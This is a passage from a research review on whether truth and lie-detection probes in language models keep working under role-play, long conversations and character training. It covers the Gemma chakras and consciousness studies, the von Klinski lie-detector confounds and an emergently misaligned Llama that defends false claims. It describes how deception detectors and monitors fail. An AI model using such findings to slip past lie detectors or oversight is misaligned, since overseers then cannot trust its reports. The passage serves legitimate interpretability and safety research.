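A context can also change the truth direction itself. Adarsh and colleagues, who compared truth vectors with and without a passage in the prompt, measured the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. Together, these determine how a fixed probe will perform. If a context rotates the truth vector by an angle θ and multiplies its length by m, a probe along the old direction sees the gap between true and false statements change by a factor of:

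m × cos θ

If a passage makes the vector 16% longer and turns it by 60 degrees, the model separates true from false more widely than before, but the old probe measures only 58% of the original gap (1.16 × 0.5). The probe's labels reverse only if the angle exceeds 90 degrees.

In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Adarsh and colleagues found the largest average lengthening, about 16%, for passages that agreed with what the model already knew. In both Llama and Mistral-Nemo-12B, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and reached its minimum near layer 15. In later layers it stayed flat for most datasets but rose again for passages that contradicted the model's knowledge.

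To test how much of this was due to the passages' content, they replaced the passages with random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs or passages meant for other statements. In Llama's final layer, contradicting passages rotated the truth vectors by 13 to 22 degrees more than these replacements did. Agreeing passages rotated them at most 2 or 3 degrees more than random text did, and up to 10 degrees less than passages meant for other statements.

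We would expect this large effect of contradiction in a believer who updates on evidence, since confirming what someone already knows should change little. But irrelevant text also turned the vectors, which updating on evidence can't explain. In the two smaller models that Adarsh and colleagues tested, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, the vectors for relevant and random text differed mainly in length rather than angle.

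Adarsh and colleagues also checked whether the angle and length correlated with changes in the probability of the words "True" and "False", and found no consistent relationship across models and datasets. Steering along the vectors did reliably reverse the models' outputs, so the vectors affect what a model writes even though their rotation predicts it poorly.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues studied role-play conversations with language models. They wrote yes-or-no questions on general facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and balanced them so that "yes" was right as often as "no". They then supplied each answer as Gemma 3 27B's response and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a logistic regression probe on these activations to distinguish factual from non-factual answers. This method gives a reading for both answers to a question,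 including the one the model would not have chosen.

They summarised the readings in a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 on the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, the question subtracts 3. A context that raises both scores equally doesn't change the margin. Because the margin is a sum, a few strongly reversed questions can outweigh many that the probe still reads correctly.

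In the opposite-day conversation, the user asks for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples follow, including one in which the model affirms that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The instruction alone greatly weakened the probe's separation of factual from non-factual answers, and the examples reversed that separation. A probe for ethical judgments also reversed, as did probes in another model, Qwen3 14B.

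A rational believer who agreed to play this game would keep their beliefs and change only what they said. Gemma's answers fit that description. A model that had lost its knowledge would have got about half of the general questions right, but Gemma got only 11.8% right, so it must have used the right answers to produce wrong ones. The probe had apparently learned to detect the answer the situation calls for, which in an ordinary prompt is also the true one.

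Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained their later probes on general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, and in both cases labelled the answers by whether they were factually correct. A probe that detected whether an answer obeyed the instruction would get half of this training data wrong.

This removes one confound, but the new training data still can't distinguish a probe for what is true from a probe for what the current speaker believes, because on opposite day the speaker still knows the truth and only says the reverse. The two probes would give different readings only when the model plays someone with different views.

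### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

For their main experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used two conversations that other models had produced. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, which they had a language model write, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They renamed the assistant Gemma in both conversations, replayed the text to the model being tested, and added a question at various points. Some questions were general and others were about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

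Over both conversations, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. The margin for questions on the topic became negative, so the probe now scored the non-factual answers higher. The accuracy of Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
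| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The readings for general facts did not reverse along with those for the topic, so the direction still worked in the same conversation and at the same kind of token. Gemma therefore had not reversed its code for truth for all topics. Unless it encodes the truth of different topics separately, something closer to its verdict on the topic must have changed, whether that verdict was its own or a character's. In most of the failures with negations, new topics and small talk, by contrast, a model could have kept its verdicts and changed only how it encoded them.

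General facts appear stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose a layer where the probe read such facts well in the conversations themselves. But the contrast between general and topical questions held in all the later layers, and also with the simpler probes that they had not trained on opposite day.

How much a rational believer would change its mind depends on the conversation. Whether Gemma has experiences is contested, and a discussion of it might contain real arguments. Lampinen and colleagues added the chakras conversation because its questions should have less ambiguous answers. Suppose a model starts by giving a claim about chakras a probability of 2%. To reach 50%, it would need evidence 49 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An assistant that goes along with an enthusiastic user would produce much the same conversation in either case, so the text is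 hardly evidence. A rational believer would barely change its estimate, but Gemma went from getting 77.8% of the answers right to getting none right.

A model can also adjust its predictions to how reliable the source of the text seems. Ravfogel et al. found that pretrained models gave a correct answer a lower probability after false sentences than after true ones. This makes sense for a system that predicts text, because a writer who has just made two false claims is more likely to make a third. But if Gemma had only adjusted to an unreliable source, it should also have predicted errors about sound and space. It still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, so its change was specific to the views of the character it had been given.

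### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argued about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the probe's readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. This is the best evidence that the readings follow the role the model is playing. A rational listener's opinion might also shift as new arguments arrive, but the shifts should shrink once both sides have made their case, and the opinion shouldn't depend on whose turn it is to speak.

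Lampinen and colleagues also added a correction to the end of the chakras conversation. The user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic, and the scripted assistant lists its own errors. This moved the readings on chakras substantially back towards the facts, but the margin didn't become positive. A rational believer who accepted the correction would have no reason left to hold the claims and would return to their original view.

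The correction also shrank the margin on general facts, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that playing a critic of its own behaviour may make the model less confident in later answers. A person who learns they were wrong about chakras might reasonably doubt their other opinions on spirituality, but would have little reason to reconsider whether sound travels through a vacuum. Without a better explanation, the smaller margin on general facts looks like drift.

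Stories shifted the probe's readings far less than the conversations had. The readings barely changed after the model had apparently written a tale, at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the Sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model called Gemma that becomes conscious. A rational believer doesn't come to believe the fiction they write, and the model behaved much like one here. The difference suggests that the readings depend less on the amount of text about a claim than on whether the model's own character has asserted it.

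Smaller models changed less. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change. The smallest model may be worse at following a long conversation, in which case it would also fail to respond to real evidence. Its stability therefore does not necessarily make it the most rational of the models.

### Steering with opposite effects

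A change in the probe's reading matters more if it affects what the model does. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test this directly, because they read the activations after the answer was in the text. Instead, they trained another probe at the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no", and steered the model along that probe's direction.

The same steering intervention made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no earlier text, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. For questions about consciousness, steering shifted answers in the same direction before and after the conversation.

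The chakras result is evidence that the model changed how it processes the direction, since its later layers responded to the same added vector in opposite ways. A researcher who tests an intervention on short prompts may therefore get the reverse of the intended effect in a long conversation. The truth readings reversed in both conversations, but the effect of steering reversed in only one. A single change of sign inside the model can't easily explain both results, although the comparison is loose because the two probes read different tokens.

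### Role-play or belief within a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that Gemma's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and that this describes the changes better than "something more anthropomorphic, such as a 'belief'". They draw on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), in which Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds describe a chatbot as playing a character. On this account, we can say what the character thinks without ascribing to the model human traits it lacks. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan, who also worked on the Gemma study, urges caution about saying that simple conversational agents literally have beliefs. In his view, they lack the means to "participate fully in the human language game of truth".

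The swings during the argument and the weak effect of stories support the role-play account. Lampinen and colleagues offer another, less convincing reason. They repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies and found similar reversals, which they take as a sign that the model need not generate a conversation to be affected by it. But a language model computes the same activations over a given text whether it wrote the text or a researcher pasted it in, so any belief that depended on those activations would also be the same in both cases. The experiment is useful because it shows that Gemma's own wording has the same effect as another model's, but it can't distinguish role-play from belief.

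Someone who thinks that a model's beliefs are bound to a context can accept all of these results and still reject the conclusion. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that each conversation with a model is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. He suspects that much talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* similarly describes the things we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", bound to the memory of a particular conversation. A quasi-belief is a state we can ascribe to a system because doing so makes sense of its behaviour.

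If they are right, the Gemma that denies having experiences at the start of a conversation and the Gemma that affirms them elsewhere are two agents who disagree, as two people might, and neither has an unstable belief. The story results also fit this view, since an agent that has only written a story has no reason to believe it.

The argument between two copies is harder for this reply to explain, because the probe's readings swing within a single conversation. A defender could say that the script contains two agents who take turns, or one agent with fragmented beliefs, like Lewis with his two maps of Princeton. Either answer is coherent, but each divides belief more finely to fit the result. Both would be more persuasive if the defender could predict where the divisions fall. The late correction in the chakras conversation raises the same problem, since one agent seems to change most of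 its beliefs when asked to review what it has said.

Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, propose a way to decide between the two accounts. They distinguish playing a character from realising it, which means having the character's mental states. The more persistently a model behaves as one character, the less reason there is to call its behaviour role-play. They also suggest checking whether a belief-like state changes with the character. If all such states change, this supports the view that the model itself has no beliefs and only simulates characters who have them. If some stay the same across characters, not everything is role-play.

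Berger and Dung cite the Gemma experiments as an example of a state that changes with the character. But the evidence is mixed by their own test, because the readings for general facts hardly changed. Someone who believes in chakras can still accept physics, so those readings may have stayed the same only because the characters agreed on the facts. A better test would use a character who denies them. Playing a role doesn't always change the readings, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts to play historical figures barely affected a truth probe.

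The probe alone cannot establish either account, and Lampinen and colleagues measured only probe readings and yes-or-no answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also measured choices in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's views on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. In tasks where the choice of tool implied a belief, the models' choices changed in line with their stated beliefs.

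This counts against the idea that long contexts change only a model's words. It is less useful for distinguishing belief from role-play, because a model playing a role thoroughly would also choose tools that suit the role. Some of the shifts may also be ordinary updating, since reading the other side's case may give a person good reason to move towards it. To separate updating from a change of role, researchers could present the same political texts to a model as articles by a named opponent in one test and as the model's own earlier words in another. Because the arguments would be identical, a much larger shift in the second test would suggest a change of role.

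## Role-played characters

The conversations that reversed Gemma's readings drew the model into a role over many turns. Two research groups instead told a model which character to play, then applied truth probes to claims that the character accepts and the ordinary assistant rejects. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the model starts to treat such claims as true, and von Klinski and colleagues tested whether lie detectors still mark them as false. Both found that a model can deny well-known facts in character while its encoding of those facts stays largely intact.

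### Claims a historical character would accept

Sturgeon and colleagues used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One claim Darwin would have believed was that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. If playing Darwin made a model score all falsehoods higher, scores for both sets would rise together, so a larger rise for the first set would suggest that the effect is tied to Darwin's own views.

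The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play each character in two ways. The simpler method was fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The deeper method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. Another model writes answers that follow the description, and Llama learns to prefer these to its own out-of-character answers. Llama then trains on descriptions of itself written as the character. For comparison, the researchers trained another version on bad medical advice. This produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more broadly.

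To compare models that had different probes, they rescaled each score s:

z = (s − s_F) / (s_T − s_F)

Here s_F and s_T are the probe's average scores for ordinary false and true statements, so z averages 0 for falsehoods and 1 for truths. The shift is the change in z after training. Suppose s_F is −2 and s_T is 2. A claim that scores −0.48 has a z of 0.38. If training raises its score to −0.28, z becomes 0.43, a shift of 0.05. The simpler fine-tuning produced a shift of about this size. The characters' false beliefs ended at a z of 0.43, while truths that the characters would also have accepted had a z of 0.86.

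The table also shows how often each model defended a claim placed in its own turn, and how often it reasoned from the claim.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The three shifts measure slightly different things. The first is the direct rise in the characters' false beliefs. The second is how much more those beliefs rose than the matched falsehoods did. The third concerns different claims, which denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them.

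The +0.124 figure also comes from layer 30, where the original model's probe ranked statements in chat format no better than chance. At layer 56, where that probe worked well, the figure for Open Character Training was +0.201. In-character fine-tuning stayed within 0.04 of zero on the same measure. The order of the three methods is therefore probably right, but the sizes of the shifts are approximate. In a separate comparison with equal amounts of training data, the shift for emergent misalignment was +0.44.

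Prompts describing a character lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including true ones, but lowered them less for the character's false beliefs than for matched falsehoods. The difference was small, though it appeared for all 15 characters. If the model had believed the character's claims within the role, their scores should have been much closer to those of accepted truths.

### Defending a claim without treating it as true

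Open Character Training made the model defend its claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, although it shifted the probe's readings less. This may be because the method rewards answers that express the character's worldview over answers that don't, and defending a claim when challenged is close to giving such an answer. A model can learn to give these answers without reclassifying the claims as true.

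After the simpler fine-tuning, the model often took back a claim while still speaking as the character. It mainly took back false claims, defending the character's false beliefs in only 14.2% of cases but truths from the character's era in 64.9%.

In the misaligned model, defending a claim is an even less reliable sign of believing it. The 56% figure covers 13 kinds of claim, including false statements about ordinary facts, and the model defended every kind at high rates, even though its probe readings for the ordinary facts had barely moved (+0.01). The model seems to have developed a general tendency to defend whatever appeared in its own turn. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, though, because it defended true statements only 35% of the time.

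Open Character Training may also have changed more than behaviour. The shift was positive for all 15 characters, and the trained models denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. The size of the shift depends heavily on the measurement method. With a probe retrained on each new model, the characters' beliefs rose by 0.201 more than the matched falsehoods at layer 56. With the original probe and the original scale, the difference was only about 0.04. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original direction but recalculated s_F and s_T from the trained model, the difference was 0.39.

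These figures differ so much because training had rotated the truth direction (its average cosine with the original was 0.40). Ordinary truths and falsehoods were probably much closer together along the old direction than before, so the same raw difference between two claims was a larger share of the distance between truths and falsehoods. Open Character Training separates behaviour from representation, but how far depends on the scale used.

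Probe readings were still related to behaviour, but too loosely for either measure to replace the other. Among the characters made by the simpler fine-tuning, the model defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below average and 27% of claims with scores one standard deviation above.

### True and false answers under one prompt

Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject the relevant facts. The characters included an astrologer, a chemist who believes in phlogiston, and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the prompts were short, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They described the character without saying how to answer. The researchers kept only questions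 that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and wrongly as the character.

Most of the eight existing probes tested on Llama ranked the assistant's answers well above the characters'. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one a character's, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. As a control, the researchers placed both answers after the same character's prompt. For example, the flat-earther's prompt came before both the claim that the Earth is flat and the assistant's correction.

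One probe's AUROC then fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Its training data paired the same true statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, so its two classes differed only in the instruction. A probe trained this way can learn to detect the instruction rather than whether the statement is true, and would then have little to detect when the prompt is the same for both answers.

The follow-up-question probe from *Did you lie?*, which reads the model's answer to a question about whether it has just lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. At the lower score, the probe tended to rank the false answers above the true ones.

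Something about the character's prompt caused these drops, not the placement of prepared answers in the model's turn. When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the assistant's prompt instead, the follow-up-question probe scored 0.991 and the instruction-based probe scored 0.819.

### Likelihood, the character's belief and compliance

When a prompt assigns the model a character, the true answer is less likely than the false one, contradicts what the character believes, and departs from the assigned role. A probe that detects any of these properties instead of truth could fail. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each property in which it always conflicts with truth.

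To test whether a probe tracks truth rather than likelihood, they used a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds in which the model appears to have answered wrongly nearly every time, another wrong answer is far more likely than the right one. A truth probe should still rank the right answer higher.

To study the character's belief, the researchers told the model to play Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so answering 42 contradicts Nora's belief without breaking any instruction.

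The compliance test required answers in a particular kind of bracket. If the question is 7 + 6 and the instructions require square brackets, the true answer appears as (13) and the false one as [11]. A probe that detects compliance will score [11] higher.

| Test on Llama | Instruction-based probe | Follow-up-question probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.399 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Character's belief | 0.747 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
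| Compliance | 0.170 | 0.141 | 1.000 |

Compliance was the most common problem. Seven of the eight existing methods scored below 0.4 on this test in Llama, as did a truth probe that the researchers had adapted to chat. The exception was a probe whose designers had deliberately reversed its direction. The same conflict between truth and obedience appeared in Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted set.

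In the likelihood test, each question comes with a line giving the correct answer. A probe could pass by checking whether the model's reply matches that line, even if the model wouldn't know the answer without it. Questions without the line would better test whether the probe detects the model's own judgment.

### Training on answers that disobey

The new probe is trained on three kinds of example. The first two are ordinary statements and their negations, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia". The third is a question with an instruction that rules out the right answer. For example, the system prompt might tell the model to always answer "No" before the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label them only by the facts, so "Yes" is labelled true even though it disobeys the instruction.

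In these examples, the false answer is always the one that follows the instruction, and the models gave it more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. A probe that relied on likelihood or compliance would get them all wrong. Since the other examples include both true and false statements without such an instruction, the probe has to rely on a feature that works in both cases.

Under the shared character prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama. A version trained without the questions about chemical symbols scored 0.975, so the extra topic wasn't responsible for the improvement. The improvement appears to come mainly from training on answers that conflict with instructions, since a similar probe trained without them scored 0.885. The perfect results on the likelihood and compliance tests are less surprising, because the training data separated truth from those two properties.

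The answers still differ in wording even though they share a prompt. An assistant may cite scientific consensus, while a conspiracy theorist calls the same claim obvious nonsense. A classifier that used only the wording might also do well. This objection applies less to the new probe because its training data use the same style for true and false statements.

Role-play examples can easily teach a probe to detect wording. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) built directions by subtracting a model's average activation in honest roles from its average in deceptive ones. They tested these directions on cases where a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it knew. Adding roles that deny their knowledge seemed to help, but the resulting direction mostly detected the wording of a denial. When a lie and an honest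 denial used the same sentence, none of the role-play directions in Llama's middle layer did better than random directions could.

The new probe did worst on characters from fiction. For a wizard from Harry Potter, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models have read so much about fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world. A question such as "Is a winged horse a living animal?" may also be ambiguous after a prompt about magic, because the model could take it to be about the story, where the answer is yes.

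Gemma 4's results are harder to explain. The follow-up-question probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 under the shared character prompt, where the new probe scored 0.988. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain.

The model may be answering the follow-up question from the character's point of view. If a model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is round and is then asked whether that was a lie, the answer in character is yes. The probe would then mark the true statement as the lie. The test with Nora might not reveal this, because its prompt describes her opinion without giving the model much reason to adopt it. Researchers could check by keeping the answers the same but removing the character's prompt before asking whether the model lied.

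### Assigned characters and long conversations

These results seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, who saw probe readings on chakras and consciousness reverse over a conversation. The three sets of experiments differed in several ways.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | von Klinski and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token read | Last token of the claim | Token that ends the turn | "Yes" or "No" |
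| Turn containing the claim | User's | Assistant's | Assistant's |
| Text before the claim | A character prompt or up to 32 questions and answers | A short prompt and one question | A conversation of several turns |
| Probe's training data | Plain statements | Statements, negations and disobedient answers | Questions with and without the opposite-day prompt |
| Result in the role | Small shift towards the character's beliefs | Facts usually rank above falsehoods | Readings reverse on the topic discussed |

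The choice of model can't explain the disagreement, because Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe scored 0.900 under the shared prompt on Gemma 3 27B, the main model in the conversation experiments. Who states the claims also seems to matter little. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the claims in the assistant's turn, and the results did not change significantly.

The token a probe reads matters, at least in short exchanges. Reading the end-of-turn token also raised an ordinary truth probe's score on Llama under the shared prompt, from 0.607 to 0.898. But von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so we don't know whether the probe's reading at that token would have stayed the same after the conversation about chakras.

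Differences in probe training are only a partial explanation. In Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples, the right answer also disobeyed an instruction, but the probe readings reversed anyway. However, their probes weren't trained on negated statements or on plain statements in the assistant's turn. Applying von Klinski and colleagues' probe to the same conversations would show whether its broader training data make a difference.

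None of the experiments varied only the length of the text, but the weaker effect of stories suggests that what the assistant has already said matters more than length. In the chakras conversation, the assistant had repeatedly endorsed claims on the topic before the test question. Von Klinski and colleagues gave their flat-earther only a short prompt and one question. Sturgeon and colleagues used longer prompts, but these consisted of biographical facts, so the character had not been arguing for the false claims either.

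Researchers could test this by having the flat-earther answer ten questions about the shape of the Earth, then applying the probe to an eleventh answer. They could repeat the test with the first ten answers replaced by equally long remarks about gardening. If the probe's readings reversed only in the first version, the cause would be the earlier claims and not the length of the conversation.

The questions may also have differed in how well the models knew the answers. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly and consistently, while Gemma got some of the chakras questions wrong even before the conversation. A role might override a weak judgment more easily than a firm one. Repeating the conversations with questions that passed the stricter filter would help settle this.

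### The default assistant as the believer

Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as its ordinary assistant character when it has no incentive to lie. They checked this by sampling five answers to each question. Under their definition, a model that plays a flat-earther and denies that the Earth is round is lying, even though it is saying what the character would say. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a falsehood can mislead a user whatever caused the model to write it. Al Zami and colleagues also equate belief with what a model consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie.

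This works well for deciding which answers a monitor should flag. We can use what an actor says offstage as evidence of their beliefs because the same person is present on and off the stage. Whether a single believer similarly lies behind all of a model's characters is disputed, and using this approach to determine what the model believes settles that question by definition.

The definition does not guarantee that any probe will work, though, because there might be no fixed direction that follows the assistant's answers once the model takes on another role. The probe scored 0.976 on these questions, which is good evidence of a stable encoding across assigned characters. This result also reduces an earlier worry about applying an unchanged probe to a prompted character, since the probe was not trained on the 15 characters.

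But the result doesn't show that the probe detects the assistant's beliefs rather than the facts. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so its default belief always matched the facts. To distinguish the two, researchers could use mistakes that the assistant makes consistently. If it always gives the same wrong date for a battle, a probe for its beliefs should mark that date as true even while the model plays another character.

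Probes may also be able to read the character's views. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a separate probe to distinguish false claims a character would accept from matched claims the character would reject. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The probe might have learned to recognise outdated theories in general. Still, if a probe's being able to read a view were enough to make it the model's belief, we might have to say that the model believed both that light needs an aether and that it doesn't.

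One argument for choosing the assistant is that developers have trained the model to return to that character by default. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an online essay, quotes a debate about whether this makes the assistant different from a character such as John F. Kennedy. Post-training might set the assistant apart, or the difference might be that Kennedy existed independently of the model, while the assistant may be nothing more than the model's conception of it. The participants treat the effect of post-training as an empirical question.

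Even consistent answers from the assistant can be poor evidence of belief. A developer might train a model to always deny having experiences, and it would then repeat the denial even when the prompt gave it no incentive to do so. The definition would count the denial as a default belief, although training might have changed only what the model says. Researchers therefore also need models whose beliefs they have verified in some other way.

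Training can change the default too. Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions, so it might have passed a test of five ordinary answers on many topics. Yet its truth readings had shifted, and it often defended false claims once they appeared in its turn. Checking only what the assistant usually says could miss such a change.

### Playing a character or realising one

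The role-play view does not need to identify a single believer for the whole model. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth, while the model's weights encode the true values. On their account, the wish to deceive belongs to the character, not the model.

On this view, the helpful assistant is also a character. Berger and Dung report that Shanahan and colleagues describe the behaviour as "role play all the way down", with no hidden agent with its own goals. Default belief would then be what one especially common character believes. A flat-earther character that contradicts this belief would be disagreeing with the assistant, and possibly nobody would be lying. Berger and Dung add that Shanahan has since suggested a more moderate view, that some systems built from language models may be best described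 as having beliefs.

On another version of the role-play view, a language model might play characters in some situations and act on its own beliefs in others, as a human actor does. Bratman's distinction between accepting a claim for a practical purpose and merely pretending would then apply to the model as it does to people. Default belief would make more sense on this version, provided the model speaks for itself when it speaks as the assistant.

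The opposing view is that a model can realise a character and not merely play it. Berger and Dung take their test of persistence from Chalmers, who argues that if a model never drops a character, calling its behaviour a performance doesn't help us predict anything, because the model would behave just as we'd expect if it had the character's beliefs. Chalmers makes this argument only about quasi-beliefs. Someone who thinks belief requires a particular kind of internal process could still distinguish two systems that always behaved alike.

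By this standard, some characters in Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments come closer to being realised than others. The character made by simple fine-tuning usually gave up its false beliefs at the first challenge, which suggests the model was performing the character. Open Character Training produced a character that usually defended its false beliefs and also reasoned from them. The ordinary assistant may be the strongest candidate, because it returns in most conversations without a special prompt. Berger and Dung consider how persistent a character must be an open question.

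What counts as persistence also depends on what we take the believer to be. If each conversation has its own quasi-agent, a character that lasts for a whole conversation could have quasi-beliefs even if it never appears again. If the only believer is the model as a whole, the same character would count as a brief performance.

The probe results for assigned characters favour the view that the model performs a character rather than fully realising it. If a model fully realised a flat-earther, we would expect it to encode "the Earth is flat" as it encodes other claims it accepts. Instead, when Llama was given the flat-earther prompt, the new probe scored 0.992 at ranking true answers above the flat-earther's. The reversed readings on chakras fit realisation better, although a probe that follows the character's view would also produce them.

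A defender of realisation could reply that the truth direction stores information the character doesn't use, while the character's beliefs lie along another direction. Berger and Dung point out that it isn't obvious how to tell a representation of the model's own beliefs from one of a character's beliefs. Probing either direction more accurately can't settle whose beliefs that direction represents.

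Researchers would need to find out which representation guides the model's decisions in the role. They could ask the flat-earther to estimate the flying time between Sydney and Santiago, which are much further apart on common flat-Earth maps than on a globe. They could then shift the activations along the truth direction and, separately, along the direction for the character's views. If only the shift along the character's direction changed the estimate, this would support the claim that the flat-earther's views function as beliefs within the role. If only the shift along the truth direction changed it, the model would be relying on the facts while its character denied them.

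## Evidence of belief that does not come from transfer

Asking a flat-earther to estimate a flying time would give evidence of belief without relying on a probe's score. We need such evidence for every failed transfer before we can call it a missed belief.

### The circularity problem

If a probe finds no sign of lying when a model denies knowing a user's gender, the probe may have missed a lie, or there may have been no lie because training only taught the model to write the denial. Researchers can't tell which without establishing what the model believes in some other way, and *Did you lie?* points out that this is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test a detector only on lies that another method has caught.

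Such tests will overstate the detector's accuracy if the lies that one method catches easily are also easy for others to catch. For example, suppose there are 100 hidden beliefs, half of them easy to detect and half hard. A first method finds 45 of the easy ones and 5 of the hard ones, and researchers use these 50 as their test set. A probe that detects 80% of easy beliefs and 20% of hard ones would find 37 of the 50, or 74%, but only 50% of the original 100.

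The simplest way to establish what a model believes is to ask it in a neutral setting, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the answer can fail to hold in other settings. They told Google's Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They suspect that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. Questioning the model in the setting that matters may not help either, because a model that is keeping up a lie would also lie in its answers.

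### Steering a model's judgments

Steering gives a different kind of evidence because it tests what an activation does, not only what a probe can read from it. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) combined steering with probes to test all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards on the same models. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads, and used controls to guard against high scores that come from the probe's own learning.

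| Standard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Separating true from false statements | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes and transfer between datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Training probes on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |

The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalist accounts define a belief by what it does, regardless of what it is made of.

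Only the result on use is independent of how well probes decode and transfer. Coherence rests partly on transfer between datasets, so it can't show whether a failed transfer test missed a belief. The result on uniformity faces the same objection as Ying and colleagues' joint probe, since training on diverse data can produce a probe that sums separate codes for different domains. The best evidence for a shared belief-like representation would be one direction that classifies statements in a domain left out of training and also changes what the model does there. Ying and colleagues' general direction classified statements in every domain, but steering along it slightly lowered the odds of correct answers.

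A change in behaviour also needn't involve belief. Adding a vector might make the word "no" more likely, or strengthen an association between two names. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes an effect that is harder to explain this way. The experiments test whether a model takes back a wrong answer it has just given. Probe readings of whether the model treated its answer as correct predicted well whether it would take the answer back, even where the readings disagreed with the facts. Steering towards "correct" made the model less likely to take the answer back, and steering towards "incorrect" made it much more likely to.

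Steering towards "incorrect" also made the model continue past the answer, instead of stopping there, and try to generate further information that it could check the answer against, such as a person's birthplace. Someone who doubts an answer does the same, and a mere bias towards "no" would not explain this behaviour.

### Reasoning from an implanted claim

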